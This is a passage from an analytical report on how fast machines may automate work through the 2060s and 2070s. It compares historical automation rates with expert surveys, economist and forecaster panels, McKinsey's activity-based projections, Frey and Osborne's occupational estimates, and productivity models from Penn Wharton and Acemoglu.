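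The example shows how a gap in computing needs could become a gap of decades, but the dates depend heavily on the assumed supply of computing. If that supply doubled every year, the 92 years would shrink to 27. Bara also puts the world's AI computing capacity at 10^22 operations a year in the example, but at 10^22 operations a second elsewhere in the paper. The per-second figure is more than 30 million times larger, and with it there would be enough computing for the physical work in about six years.

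Computing power may not be the main obstacle. Epoch AI found that the largest models for robotic manipulation typically train with about 1% of the computing power used for leading AI models in other fields, so developers could train much larger ones if they thought it would help. This doesn't directly contradict Bara, whose estimates are for running robots, not training them.

*Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026) identifies a different obstacle, which is that most robots that perform a skill in a demonstration have not shown they can do it with new objects or in new places. Warehouse robots pick items with over 99% reliability because firms can arrange the building around them. Robots have also folded laundry and tidied up in homes they had not seen before. But as of February 2026, they had shown only fragments of the skill needed to assemble IKEA furniture.

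This fits the history of automation better than a divide between mental and physical work. Threshing grain and painting car bodies are physical tasks, but machines could take them over long ago because a wheat field and a paint shop are far more uniform than a stranger's kitchen. Unpredictable surroundings may be a better guide than physical effort to which tasks people will keep.

*Fact checking Moravec's paradox*, an essay in the online newsletter AI as Normal Technology, argues that nobody has tested the paradox and that it cannot predict which tasks will be hard for AI. Researchers pay little attention to tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, or hard for both, such as predicting hit songs. The tasks that remain are easy for one and hard for the other, so they seem to fit the paradox. Recognising objects in pictures was a standard example of a task easy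 for people and hard for computers until deep learning brought a sudden improvement around 2012. The same could happen in robotics, so the paradox is a weak reason to assume that physical work will not be automated before the 2060s.

### If AI raises the rate

In July 2026 the blogger Bayesian Investor argued that the long-term trend no longer applies. AI systems now apply what they learn from one task to others, which earlier machines could not do. Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from this. Bayesian Investor points to rapid growth in the length of tasks AI can complete, and expects robots to do general labour as well as a typical person by around 2030.

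If that is right, a projection to 2065 from the historical rate is far too low. The evidence for faster automation is much stronger for cognitive work than for physical work, though. Bayesian Investor assumes that progress on cognitive tasks will extend to physical ones, but Rivière and Denain found that most robots had yet to demonstrate that they could carry skills over to new settings.

Faster automation of cognitive work could also coincide with slower automation of physical work. Suppose that half of the tasks people did in 2023 were cognitive and half were physical. If machines took over the cognitive half at the computer sector's 4.2% a year and the physical half at 0.85%, their share of those tasks would be 56% by 2065 and 62% by 2075. That is only slightly more than the 51% and 59% that a steady 1.7% a year would give. Even if machines took over every cognitive task by 2065 but no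 physical ones, the share would be 50%.

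## What share have surveyed experts expected by the 2060s?

AI researchers have generally expected automation to go much faster than it has in the past. When Gruetzemacher and colleagues surveyed them in 2018, their median forecast was a 50% chance that AI could do 99% of all paid tasks within 50 years, by about 2068. At the historical pace of 1.7% a year, machines would take over 57% of those tasks in the same period.

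Gruetzemacher and colleagues recruited respondents at three conferences in the summer of 2018: two large AI conferences in Stockholm and a smaller one in Prague on human-level AI. They approached attendees at random and collected 406 email addresses. Of those people, 164 completed the survey, including 45 from the Prague conference.

Respondents first estimated the percentage of people's paid tasks that AI could feasibly complete. The median answers were 21.5% at the time, 40% in five years and 60% in ten. Gruetzemacher and colleagues then named a percentage of these tasks and asked in how many years there would be a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI systems could collectively complete that share at least as well as a typical person. The table converts the median answers to calendar years.

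| Share of 2018's paid tasks that AI could do | One-in-ten chance by | Even odds by | Nine-in-ten chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2023 | 2028 | 2047 |
| 90% | 2028 | 2043 | 2068 |
| 99% | 2043 | 2068 | 2117 |

Respondents expected AI to manage 60% of tasks by 2028 when asked to estimate a percentage, but 50% when asked to estimate a date.

They also disagreed with each other far more than the medians suggest. Even their estimates of what AI could already do in 2018 varied enormously. The mean wait for a 50% chance that AI could do 99% of tasks was 78 years, compared with a median of 50, because some people gave very distant dates. Fifteen respondents gave at least one date more than 5,000 years away, which Gruetzemacher and colleagues took to mean "never". All fifteen gave such a date for 99% of tasks, and five gave one even for 50% of tasks. The medians seem to exclude these answers,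 which would make the medians slightly too early.

The Prague attendees, who made up more than a quarter of the sample, expected every milestone sooner than the others did, and with less uncertainty. People who travel to a conference on human-level AI probably find it more plausible than most researchers do.

### Five times the historical rate

Respondents thought AI could already do 21.5% of the tasks, which left 78.5%. For that share to fall to 10% in 25 years, AI would have to become capable of 8.2% of the remaining tasks each year. For it to fall to 1% in 50 years, the annual rate would have to be 8.7%. Both rates are about five times the historical rate of 1.7%.

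The medians also imply that the rate rises from 5.4% a year up to 2023 to 8.1% for the following five years and 9.2% from 2028 onward.

However, these rates describe technical potential, while the historical rate describes adoption. Gruetzemacher and colleagues set no limit on cost. A robot that cleaned hotel rooms as well as a person but cost ten times as much would count toward the 99%, although few hotels would buy it.

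If machines take over each task thirty years after AI first becomes able to do it, roughly the time electricity took to spread, the share automated by 2068 would be the share that was feasible in 2038. On the respondents' medians, that is about 84%, or 3.7% a year, still more than twice the historical rate. With a lag of about 41 years, the share would be 57%, the same as if the historical pace had continued. Someone could therefore accept the researchers' forecast of what AI will be able to do and still expect work to be automated no faster than it has been since 1950.

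A uniform lag of four decades seems long for software, which firms can install much faster than they once rewired factories. It is more plausible for work that needs new buildings, machines or laws.

### Every task by 2047, every job by 2116

Most surveys have asked when machines will be able to do everything, rather than what share they will be able to do by a certain year. Gruetzemacher and colleagues list several. In 2012, Müller and Bostrom gathered 170 responses from AI researchers and others, whose median date for a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 2040. In a later survey by Walsh, two groups of AI and robotics experts gave 2065 and 2061. Readers of an online article about a poker-playing program gave 2039 when asked the same question.

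In the 2019 survey in *Forecasting AI Progress*, experts gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to do 90% of the tasks in O\*NET by 2060. If AI could do none of those tasks in 2019, this implies that the share it can't do would shrink at an average continuous rate of 5.6% a year.

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed authors from leading AI conferences in 2016, 2022 and 2023. It asked about two milestones. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour arrives when, for every occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply. Both definitions concern feasibility, and both exclude work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. Grace and colleagues report these even-odds dates:

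| Survey | Participants | HLMI | Full automation of labour | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap is strange because jobs are made of tasks. Once machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, they should be able to do every job too, so full automation of labour should arrive no later than HLMI. The researchers instead expected it about 70 to 100 years after HLMI.

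Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the answers differ, but they point out some differences between the two sets of questions. Before asking about all occupations, they asked about truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers. They then asked respondents to think of an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable and estimate when that would happen. Someone who has just tried to think of the hardest job to automate will probably give a later date for all jobs than someone who hasn't.

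Only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so those asked about occupations could allow for wars or economic collapse. This could explain part of the seventy-year gap, but it could explain all of it only if respondents thought such disruptions very likely.

Respondents may also have understood "task" more narrowly than intended. They may have thought of separate activities, such as translating a page or sorting a parcel, and forgotten that an occupation also includes tasks like noticing what needs doing and coping with unexpected events. If so, the later dates are the better guide to when machines could do all work, and the HLMI dates are closer to a forecast for the tasks that people readily think of. Grace and colleagues do not test these explanations against each other.

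Sample size doesn't explain the gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation of labour. In 2023, 1,714 researchers answered about HLMI and 774 about full automation of labour, and the gap also appeared in both earlier surveys.

### What researchers said about 2063 and 2073

Even a smaller change of wording can move the forecasts by more than a decade. AI Impacts asked half of the respondents to name the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached. It gave the other half three fixed dates and asked how likely the milestone was by each. In 2023, respondents given the first version expected a 50% chance of HLMI within 17 years, while those given the second expected it within 34 years.

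*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives the raw answers to each version, including direct estimates for 2063 and 2073, which need no curve-fitting.

| What researchers estimated in 2023 | Median answer | Middle 70% of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Years until even odds of HLMI | 20 (2043) | 7 to 50 |
| Chance of HLMI by 2063 | 50% | 10% to 95% |
| Years until even odds of full automation of labour | 70 (2093) | 20 to 200 |
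| Chance of full automation of labour by 2073 | 10% | 0% to 60% |

Depending on the question, a typical researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2063, or only a 10% chance that they would be able to do every job by 2073.

Changes between surveys also raise doubts about how respondents arrive at the long-range dates. From 2022 to 2023, forecasts for 32 specific achievements, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, moved earlier by an average of one year, while the HLMI date moved by 13 years and the date for full automation of labour by 48. If respondents had based their long-range forecasts on their views about particular tasks, those dates would probably have moved much less. The mood after the launch of ChatGPT may account for some of the change.

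Adamczewski argues that the two milestones are one question in different words, and that analysts should pool the answers. One reason is that articles usually cite only the earlier date. Of seven he found that cited either date from the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date and none gave only the later one. Giving the two questions equal weight, he estimates a 20% chance that machines will be able to do all tasks or occupations by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.

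The pooled date falls within the period this report covers, but it is a compromise between two sets of answers that disagree. Opinion is especially divided on full automation of labour. For 2080 and 2100, many respondents' fitted forecasts are close to zero and many others are close to 100%, with fewer in between, so the median can fall at a value that hardly anyone holds. Adamczewski has only moderate confidence in pooling the questions and very little in his choice of the median over the average. That choice matters most for distant dates. If he averages the probabilities, as AI Impacts did, the chance of full automation of labour does not reach 80% until 2843, because a minority of respondents put it near zero even centuries from now.

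No finite yearly rate corresponds to a forecast of 100%, so comparing these dates with the historical pace requires a slightly lower figure. If "everything" means 99% of the tasks people did at the time of the survey, the 2023 survey's date for HLMI implies a rate of 19% a year, Adamczewski's pooled date implies 9%, and the 2023 survey's date for full automation of labour implies 5%. The most distant date in the series, 2164, implies 3.2%. If "everything" means only 90% of tasks, each rate is half as large, and the lowest becomes 1.6%, almost exactly the historical pace.

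Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not in forecasting. AI researchers also have no special knowledge of how quickly hospitals or building firms adopt new machines, which is partly why later surveys have included economists.

### What economists and forecasters expect for 2050

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues surveyed five groups about growth and employment for *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (2026). The respondents were 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters (people with an exceptional record in forecasting tournaments) and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average, and only about 3% of the experts contacted completed it. Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists' answers because European and less experienced economists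 were overrepresented.

Respondents considered three scenarios for what AI can do by 2030, as cheaply and reliably as people do it today:

- In the slow scenario, AI can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day, and robots can unload dishwashers in some homes.
- In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all such jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere people can.
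- In the rapid scenario, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks.

Economists on average gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario a 13% chance, and the public gave it 18%.

The table shows the median forecasts for 2050. "Overall" means a respondent's forecast that accounts for all scenarios, and "AI experts" combines company employees and policy researchers. For comparison, the American economy has recently grown by about 2.4% a year, and 62.6% of adults were working or looking for work in January 2025.

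| Group | Yearly growth, overall | Yearly growth, rapid scenario | Adults in the labour force, overall | Adults in the labour force, rapid scenario |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.5% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 3.0% | 5.3% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 4.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| General public | 2.8% | 4.5% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

Economists therefore expect more than half of American adults to be in the labour force in 2050, even if machines have by then been better than people at most tasks for twenty years. Part of the decline they forecast would happen without AI, as the population ages. Karger and colleagues compare the rapid scenario with the slow one and attribute about 4 percentage points of the decline to AI, or roughly 10 million lost jobs.

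These figures cannot be converted into a share of tasks automated, because employment can hold up while machines take over tasks, as it has since 1950. Labour force participation of 55% in 2050 could occur with very little automation after 2030, or with a great deal of automation and plenty of new work. In their written explanations, the reason economists gave most often for expecting only modest growth was that new technologies spread slowly and unevenly. They compared AI with electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to raise productivity measurably.

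Researchers who expect AI to be capable of 99% of tasks and economists who expect modest changes in employment could therefore both be right. Similarly, Karger and colleagues found that people in their sample disagreed about the economy of 2050 mainly because they disagreed about how highly capable AI would affect it, and much less because they disagreed about how soon such AI would arrive.

The median forecasts also leave out considerable uncertainty. The economists' combined forecasts for the rapid scenario give about a one-in-seven chance that less than 45% of adults will be in the labour force in 2050. The yearly US figure has not been below 60% since the 1960s.

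The forecasts for different kinds of work conflict with the idea that physical jobs will be the last to disappear. In the rapid scenario, economists expect skilled trades and industrial work to shrink from 13% of the labour force in 2025 to 8% in 2050, while care and service jobs grow from 46% to 57%. They expect business and analytical work to stay at about 20%, but AI experts and superforecasters expect it to shrink to 18% and 16% respectively. Economists may be extrapolating from the long decline of factory employment, whereas arguments based on Moravec's paradox start from which tasks are hard for AI.

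A shorter-term forecast is broadly consistent with the economists' figures. Metaculus' *Introducing the Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* reports that forecasters on the prediction site expect American employment to fall by about 3% by 2035, while the Bureau of Labor Statistics projects growth of about 3%. The forecasters expect employment to fall by 17.2% in the occupations most exposed to AI and grow by 4.6% in the least exposed.

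### The expert panel of 2026

The Forecasting Research Institute, which worked on the study by Karger and colleagues, also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). LEAP's members include AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers and economists. They answer a new set of questions roughly every month.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports when experts surveyed in April and May 2026 expected artificial general intelligence. The median expert saw an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that it existed. If that happened, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Multiplying these figures gives a rough overall chance of 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with even odds in the late 2050s, somewhat later than the widely quoted date of 2050.

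The panel's definition covers much less than HLMI does. The system has to outperform nine in ten professionals on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It doesn't have to do any physical tasks, so if half of all tasks were non-physical, a system could qualify while doing only 45% of all tasks. It may also cost up to five times as much as the equivalent human labour, and most employers would keep the human at that price.

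Experts on the panel have raised their expectations of AI. Of those who answered the question twice, 38% thought in mid-2025 that AI's effect by 2040 would most likely be comparable to that of a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Nine months later, 53% thought so.

In the survey of June and July 2026, the median expert forecast that advanced economies would be growing by 5% a year in 2050 if AI progress was rapid, compared with about 2% over the past two decades. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* also reports that the median expert saw a one-in-ten chance of growth of at least 10%. The 5% forecast is well above the 3.5% that economists gave Karger and colleagues for the United States in the rapid scenario, and close to the 5.3% that AI experts gave them. The two questions cover different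 countries, so the comparison is approximate.

### Did experts give rapid progress a 23% chance?

In 2025 the institute misreported one of the panel's best-known results, writing that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid AI progress by 2030. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) pointed out that the institute had actually asked "what percent of LEAP panelists will choose" each scenario as the best match at the end of 2030. The 23% was therefore a predicted share of votes, not a probability. Someone who was certain of moderate progress could still expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid".

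The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, showed that asking for the chance of a "rapid" verdict from the panel would not solve the problem either. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance, and thinks the panel would report it 90% of the time if it had happened and 20% of the time if it had not. The chance of a "rapid" verdict is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2, or 36%. Nobody can tell how many respondents answered the question as worded, but at least one superforecaster admitted to misreading it.

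The institute corrected its report. Its researchers defended the question by saying that they can count the votes and score the forecasts in 2030, whereas people may still disagree about which scenario came true. They also said the mistake had little effect on the report's main findings, and titotal accepted that it did not invalidate the rest of the work. Karger and colleagues later asked for probabilities, but still about which scenario a panel of experts would judge the best match. The 2050 forecasts they collected for the rapid scenario avoid the problem because respondents assumed that scenario.

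A second objection in the 2025 post was that even the slow scenario described very advanced AI, so sceptics had no suitable option, which may have pushed answers toward faster progress. But Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with actual progress over the following 18 months and found that experts had expected too little, and superforecasters even less. This makes it hard to argue that such surveys generally exaggerate progress.

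### How much of this would narrow AI do?

None of these researchers asked what share of work narrow AI alone would take over. Machines of any kind can achieve HLMI and full automation of labour, and the growth and employment forecasts combine the effects of narrow and general AI.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues came closest to distinguishing narrow from general AI, by asking separately about AI systems collectively and about a single, broadly capable system. The median respondent gave even odds that AI systems collectively could do 90% of tasks within 25 years, and that a single system could within 32.5 years. This suggests that respondents expected a collection of specialised programs to reach that level first. For 99% of tasks, both medians were 50 years.

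They meant the collective version to capture narrow AI, but its wording did not exclude general AI. A respondent who expected one general system to master 99% of tasks in 2068 would naturally also give 2068 for AI systems collectively, since that system would be one of them. This may be why the medians for 99% were identical. To isolate narrow AI, a survey would have to ask what share of today's tasks machines could do in 2065 if nobody had built general AI by then.

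## What do studies of individual work activities project?

Some researchers build their projections by estimating when machines will take over each of the activities that make up people's work. The best known of these studies, the McKinsey Global Institute's *Harnessing automation for a future that works* (2017), estimates that machines could take over half of work activities by 2055, give or take twenty years. The central date implies an automation rate of 1.8% a year, almost the same as the historical rate of 1.7%.

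### From 2,000 activities to a date

McKinsey's researchers divided about 800 occupations from American labour statistics into about 2,000 activities. A shop assistant, for instance, greets customers, answers questions about products, takes payments and tidies the shelves. Occupations often share activities, so the list is much shorter than O\*NET's list of tasks.

The researchers then judged which of 18 capabilities each activity needs, such as understanding language, recognising patterns, handling objects or sensing emotion, and what level of each it requires. They also estimated when machines would reach each level. An activity becomes technically possible to automate only when machines are good enough at every capability it needs. For example, if machines can already look up products and speak, but will not understand customers' questions well enough until 2027, answering those questions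 becomes technically possible to automate in 2027.

Three delays follow that date. Engineers have to turn the capability into a product. The product then has to become cheaper than the wages of the people it would replace, which happens sooner in rich countries than in poor ones. Finally, firms adopt it along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again. McKinsey based the speed of adoption on earlier technologies, which took between eight and 28 years after going on sale to approach full use.

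Suppose an activity that takes up 1% of all working hours becomes technically possible to automate in 2025. A product goes on sale in 2030, its price falls below the cost of wages in 2035, and half of all firms use it by 2045. Technical potential rises by one percentage point in 2025, but adoption takes until 2045 to rise by half a point.

These delays account for most of the wait until 2055. The McKinsey Global Institute estimated that technology demonstrated by 2017 could already do about half of all paid activities, although it could fully automate fewer than 5% of occupations. Actual use would therefore take another 38 years to reach that half. This is close to 41 years, the lag at which the forecasts of AI researchers surveyed in 2018 would imply automation no faster than its historical pace.

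*The economic potential of generative AI* (2023) revised McKinsey's earlier dates. It projected that machines would take over half of 2023's work activities by some point between 2030 and 2060, with a midpoint of 2045. The table converts both projections to yearly rates and shows where each rate would lead if it stayed constant.

| Projection | Half of activities by | Implied automation rate | Share taken over by 2065 | Share taken over by 2075 |
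|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017, early | 2035 | 3.9% a year | 84% | 89% |
| 2017, central | 2055 | 1.8% a year | 58% | 65% |
| 2017, late | 2075 | 1.2% a year | 44% | 50% |
| 2023, early | 2030 | 9.9% a year | 98% | 99% |
| 2023, central | 2045 | 3.2% a year | 73% | 81% |
| 2023, late | 2060 | 1.9% a year | 54% | 62% |

The last two columns are extrapolations, not McKinsey's forecasts. An S-shaped curve does not rise at a constant rate. Each row's shares refer to the work people did in either 2017 or 2023.

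### Is the match with history a coincidence?

McKinsey's researchers based the speed of adoption in their model on how quickly earlier technologies spread, which makes a result near the historical rate less surprising. The rest of the timing came from judgements about future capabilities and costs, which the method didn't require to match the past.

The central date also gives little information by itself, because 2055 is the midpoint between an early and a late scenario whose rates differ by a factor of three. Averaging the two rates instead of the two dates would give 2.5% a year, and machines would reach the halfway point in about 2044. Almost any plausible historical rate would have fallen inside the range.

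The two figures also measure somewhat different things. McKinsey's projection covers working time worldwide, including countries where low wages delay automation, while the historical 1.7% is for American private business and could be twice the true rate. So the match is mostly a coincidence and doesn't confirm either number.

### Why potential rose faster than adoption

McKinsey's estimate of the share of working time that could technically be automated rose from about half in its 2017 study to between 60% and 70% in its 2023 study, mainly because McKinsey judged that machines could now understand language as well as the typical person. In 2017 it had expected them to reach that level in 2027 at the earliest. About a quarter of working time goes to activities that need this ability, and for many of those activities it was the only ability machines had still lacked.

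Adoption could not jump as technical potential did. A better language model lets engineers start building a product sooner, but firms still have to buy the product, reorganise around it and check that it works. So although most of the new potential appeared within a few months, the projected halfway date moved only ten years earlier, from 2055 to 2045.

Yee and colleagues' November 2025 estimate of 57% of American working hours comes from a late scenario, which assumes less capable machines. The 60–70% estimate was for the world in an early scenario. The early scenario for the United States in 2025 gives 65%, so the 57% is not a downward revision.

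The kind of work machines could do has changed more than the total amount. In 2017 McKinsey's researchers judged physical work in predictable surroundings, along with collecting and processing data, to be the easiest to automate. In the 2025 estimate, software accounted for 44 of the 57 percentage points and robots for 13. Since physical activities take up about 35% of American working hours, robots could do a little over a third of physical work, and software could do about two thirds of the rest.

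Cost is a major reason adoption falls short of that potential. Yee and colleagues report that an advanced humanoid robot costs between $150,000 and $500,000, and that the price would have to fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 before many employers bought one. Most such robots also run for only two to four hours on a charge. Software spreads more easily, but it can still take many years. In 2023, only about one in five companies ran most of its applications in the cloud, almost two decades after cloud services became widely available.

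Even so, McKinsey now projects much faster automation in the near future than it used to. Yee and colleagues estimate that in their midpoint scenario, automation could be worth $2.9 trillion a year in the United States by 2030. They add up the wages for the hours that machines would take over. American wages and salaries came to roughly $10.5 trillion in 2024, so in this scenario machines would take over about 28% of work, weighted by pay, in six years. That is 5.4% a year, three times the historical rate.

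The newest projection is faster still. *McKinsey* (Estrada 2026), a Fortune article on a study that McKinsey published in September, reports that automation could absorb half of American working hours by 2035. If machines took over half of the hours worked in 2025 within ten years, the rate would be 6.9% a year. In 2017, the earliest projected date for reaching half was also 2035, but that projection covered the whole world.

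The study predicts far less upheaval in employment than that figure might suggest. In *Workforce in motion*, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) estimate that about 11 million workers in shrinking occupations, or about 7% of American workers, may have to find a different kind of job. The number could be between six and 16 million, depending on how quickly firms automate. They think the economy could create more jobs over the decade than automation replaces. More than 70% of workers may spend over 15% of their time on new tasks, so much of the change would happen within jobs that survive.

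McKinsey has a commercial interest in these projections. The Institute says that the firm's partners pay for its research and that no business or government commissions it. But those partners also earn fees by advising companies on automation, and large estimates of what machines can do help sell that advice. The 2017 projection was not extravagant, since its central case was business as usual. However, outsiders can't easily check the judgements behind the capability ratings and cost estimates, and the latest scenarios assume an acceleration that starts almost immediately.

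### What Frey and Osborne's 47% measured

The most widely quoted figure about automation comes from a study of whole occupations instead of individual activities. In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne estimated that 47% of American workers were in occupations at high risk of automation.

Frey and Osborne first had a group of machine learning researchers read descriptions of 70 occupations and label each one 1 if computer-controlled equipment could do all of its tasks, given enough data, and 0 if not. Frey and Osborne then described every occupation with nine O\*NET ratings for things that were hard for computers, such as finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. They trained a statistical model on the 70 labelled occupations and used it to estimate the probability of automation for each of 702 occupations. Those above 70% counted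 as high risk, and they employed 47% of workers.

The share of workers at high risk depends on the 70% cut-off, which can separate occupations that are almost equally likely to be automatable. In an economy with two equally large occupations, one with a probability of 71% and the other with 69%, Frey and Osborne's method would put half of all workers at high risk.

Frey and Osborne also set no date for the 47%. They wrote that the occupations might become automatable over "some unspecified number of years, perhaps a decade or two", and they did not estimate whether or when employers would use the technology. Reading the figure as 47% of work within twenty years would give a rate of 3.2% a year, but it would treat occupations that could technically be automated as tasks that employers will have automated.

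Estimates of automation risk are much lower when they are based on workers' tasks rather than their job titles. In a 2016 study for the OECD, Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn used workers' own accounts of their tasks. People with the same job title often do different things, and many in occupations rated high-risk spend time on work that is hard to automate, such as dealing with customers. Using the same 70% cut-off, the study found that only 9% of jobs were at high risk.

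### The Penn Wharton projection to 2075

In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, a September 2025 brief from the Penn Wharton Budget Model at the University of Pennsylvania, Arnon projects that generative AI will add little to American output through 2075. The estimated total gain is 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. An economy that would have produced $100 in 2075 without generative AI would produce $103.70 with it.

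Arnon's estimate starts from exposure scores by Tyna Eloundou and several colleagues, who sorted O\*NET tasks into five categories according to how much of each task AI could do well. Arnon ignores tasks if AI could do less than half of the work in them, and weights each remaining task by the midpoint of its category. He follows a method that the economist Daron Acemoglu used in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), but weights the categories differently. The table applies both sets of weights to an invented job with ten equally important tasks.

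| How much of the task AI could do | Tasks in the job | Penn Wharton weight | Acemoglu's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less than half | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| 50–90% | 3 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 90–99% | 2 | 0.95 | 0.75 |
| All of it | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| **Exposure of the whole job** | | **50%** | **25%** |

The gap is about as wide for the whole economy. Arnon finds that 40% of work, weighted by pay, is exposed, while Acemoglu finds 20%. Arnon argues that Acemoglu misread the scores. Eloundou and colleagues had given the 50–90% category a score of 0.5 for convenience, but Acemoglu took this to mean that AI could do exactly half of each task in the category, so these tasks fell just short of his threshold. The criticism looks fair, since Eloundou and colleagues defined the category as a range.

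The share of tasks exposed to AI averages about 76% in office and administrative support, 63% in computing and mathematics, 23% among doctors, nurses and other health practitioners, and under 3% in cleaning and grounds maintenance. AI could do between 90% and 99% of the work in more than a quarter of American jobs, but all of it in only about 1%.

Arnon then multiplies exposure by three more numbers:

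- the share of exposed tasks that are worth automating, which he sets at 23%
- the saving in labour costs on those tasks, which starts at 25% and rises to 40%
- labour's share of income from those tasks

Generative AI would at first affect a little over 9% of the economy (23% of 40%). Arnon expects this share to rise to about 15% over two decades, partly because more tasks become profitable to automate and partly because the most exposed industries are growing fastest. If labour earns 60% of the income from these tasks, the eventual gain is 15% × 40% × 60%, or 3.6%, which is close to his figure for 2075.

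Arnon bases the timing of adoption on the history of personal computers, the internet, smartphones and cloud computing. About ten years after each reached the mass market, 40% to 50% of workers were using it at work, and adoption then slowed. Arnon combines the four adoption curves and extends them to 35 years, starting from the launch of ChatGPT in 2022. In this projection, firms adopt generative AI almost fully by about 2040, with little new adoption afterwards. The boost to productivity growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in 2032 and then fades to less than 0.04 points.

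By this report's measure, the projected automation rate is a small fraction of the historical rate. Even if machines did all of the work in the affected 15% of the economy by 2075, the rate would average 0.3% a year over fifty years. Counting only the labour saved, which is 40% of that 15%, gives about 0.1%. The 2017 McKinsey study projected that automation would add 0.8 to 1.4 percentage points a year to global productivity growth, at least four times Arnon's peak.

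Much of the difference comes from scope. Arnon's projection covers only generative AI, not the robots and ordinary software that have automated work for decades, so its rate would add to theirs. It also leaves out new products, new tasks and any effect of AI on research. The larger problem for a projection to 2075 is that the exposure scores describe what people in 2023 thought language models could do. Arnon assumes that costs will fall and that more of the exposed tasks will become profitable to automate, but he doesn't account for AI learning to do tasks outside the list, much as a fifty-year projection made in 1985 from spreadsheets and word processors would have missed the internet.

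### Acemoglu's ten-year estimate

Acemoglu's own projection shaped much of the later debate, though it covers only ten years and does not reach the 2060s. He multiplied his 20% exposure estimate by the same 23% and concluded that AI would affect 4.6% of tasks within a decade. Saving about 14% of the total cost of those tasks would raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over the ten years. He then lowered this to less than 0.53%, because the early experiments had tested AI on tasks that are easy to learn and have clear measures of success, and he expected smaller gains on harder ones. If machines took over the affected tasks completely, about 0.5% of all tasks would be automated each year.

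Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel, in *AI and Growth* (2024), put other published estimates into Acemoglu's formula. Their results ranged from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, with a median of 0.68. The median implies about as much extra growth in one year as Acemoglu expected in ten. Differences this large are almost unavoidable when several uncertain shares are multiplied together, because doubling three of them raises the result eightfold.

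The most questionable of these numbers is the 23% that Acemoglu and Arnon both use. It comes from a 2024 study of computer vision (software that interprets images) by Maja Svanberg and colleagues, who estimated the share of pay for visual tasks that a firm could profitably save if it had to develop its own system. The share of tasks worth automating with language models is probably higher than 23%, because one company trains the model and millions of customers share the cost.

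### When it pays to automate only part of a task

*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), by several researchers from that study, no longer assumes that a firm automates a task completely or not at all. In its model, the firm chooses how accurate its AI should be, and people do whatever the AI can't.

The argument rests on scaling laws, the finding that AI models improve predictably but ever more slowly as developers add data, computing power and size. Raising accuracy from good to nearly perfect can cost many times more than raising it from poor to good. The wages saved don't grow to match, because little human work is left by then. At some point, another dollar spent on accuracy saves less than a dollar in wages, so a firm trying to minimize costs will stop there.

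Suppose a firm pays people $100,000 a year to inspect photographs of its products for faults. Software that can do 80% of the work costs $10,000 a year, and that cost quadruples each time the firm halves the share of the work left for people.

| Work left to people | Software | Wages | Total for one firm | Total per firm if ten share the software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | $2,500 | $40,000 | $42,500 | $40,250 |
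| 20% | $10,000 | $20,000 | $30,000 | $21,000 |
| 10% | $40,000 | $10,000 | $50,000 | $14,000 |
| 5% | $160,000 | $5,000 | $165,000 | $21,000 |

A firm that pays for the software alone does best by leaving 20% of the inspecting to people. Automating 95% would cost it more than using no software. If ten firms share the cost, each does best by leaving only 10% to people, but full automation still doesn't pay.

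Li and colleagues use entropy, a measure of how uncertain the right answer is, to estimate how much human work AI saves at a given level of accuracy. People take longer over decisions with many possible answers, and more accurate AI leaves them less uncertainty to resolve. Nearly complete automation therefore tends to suit simple tasks with few steps, while a small amount of help from AI tends to suit tasks with many steps and many possible answers.

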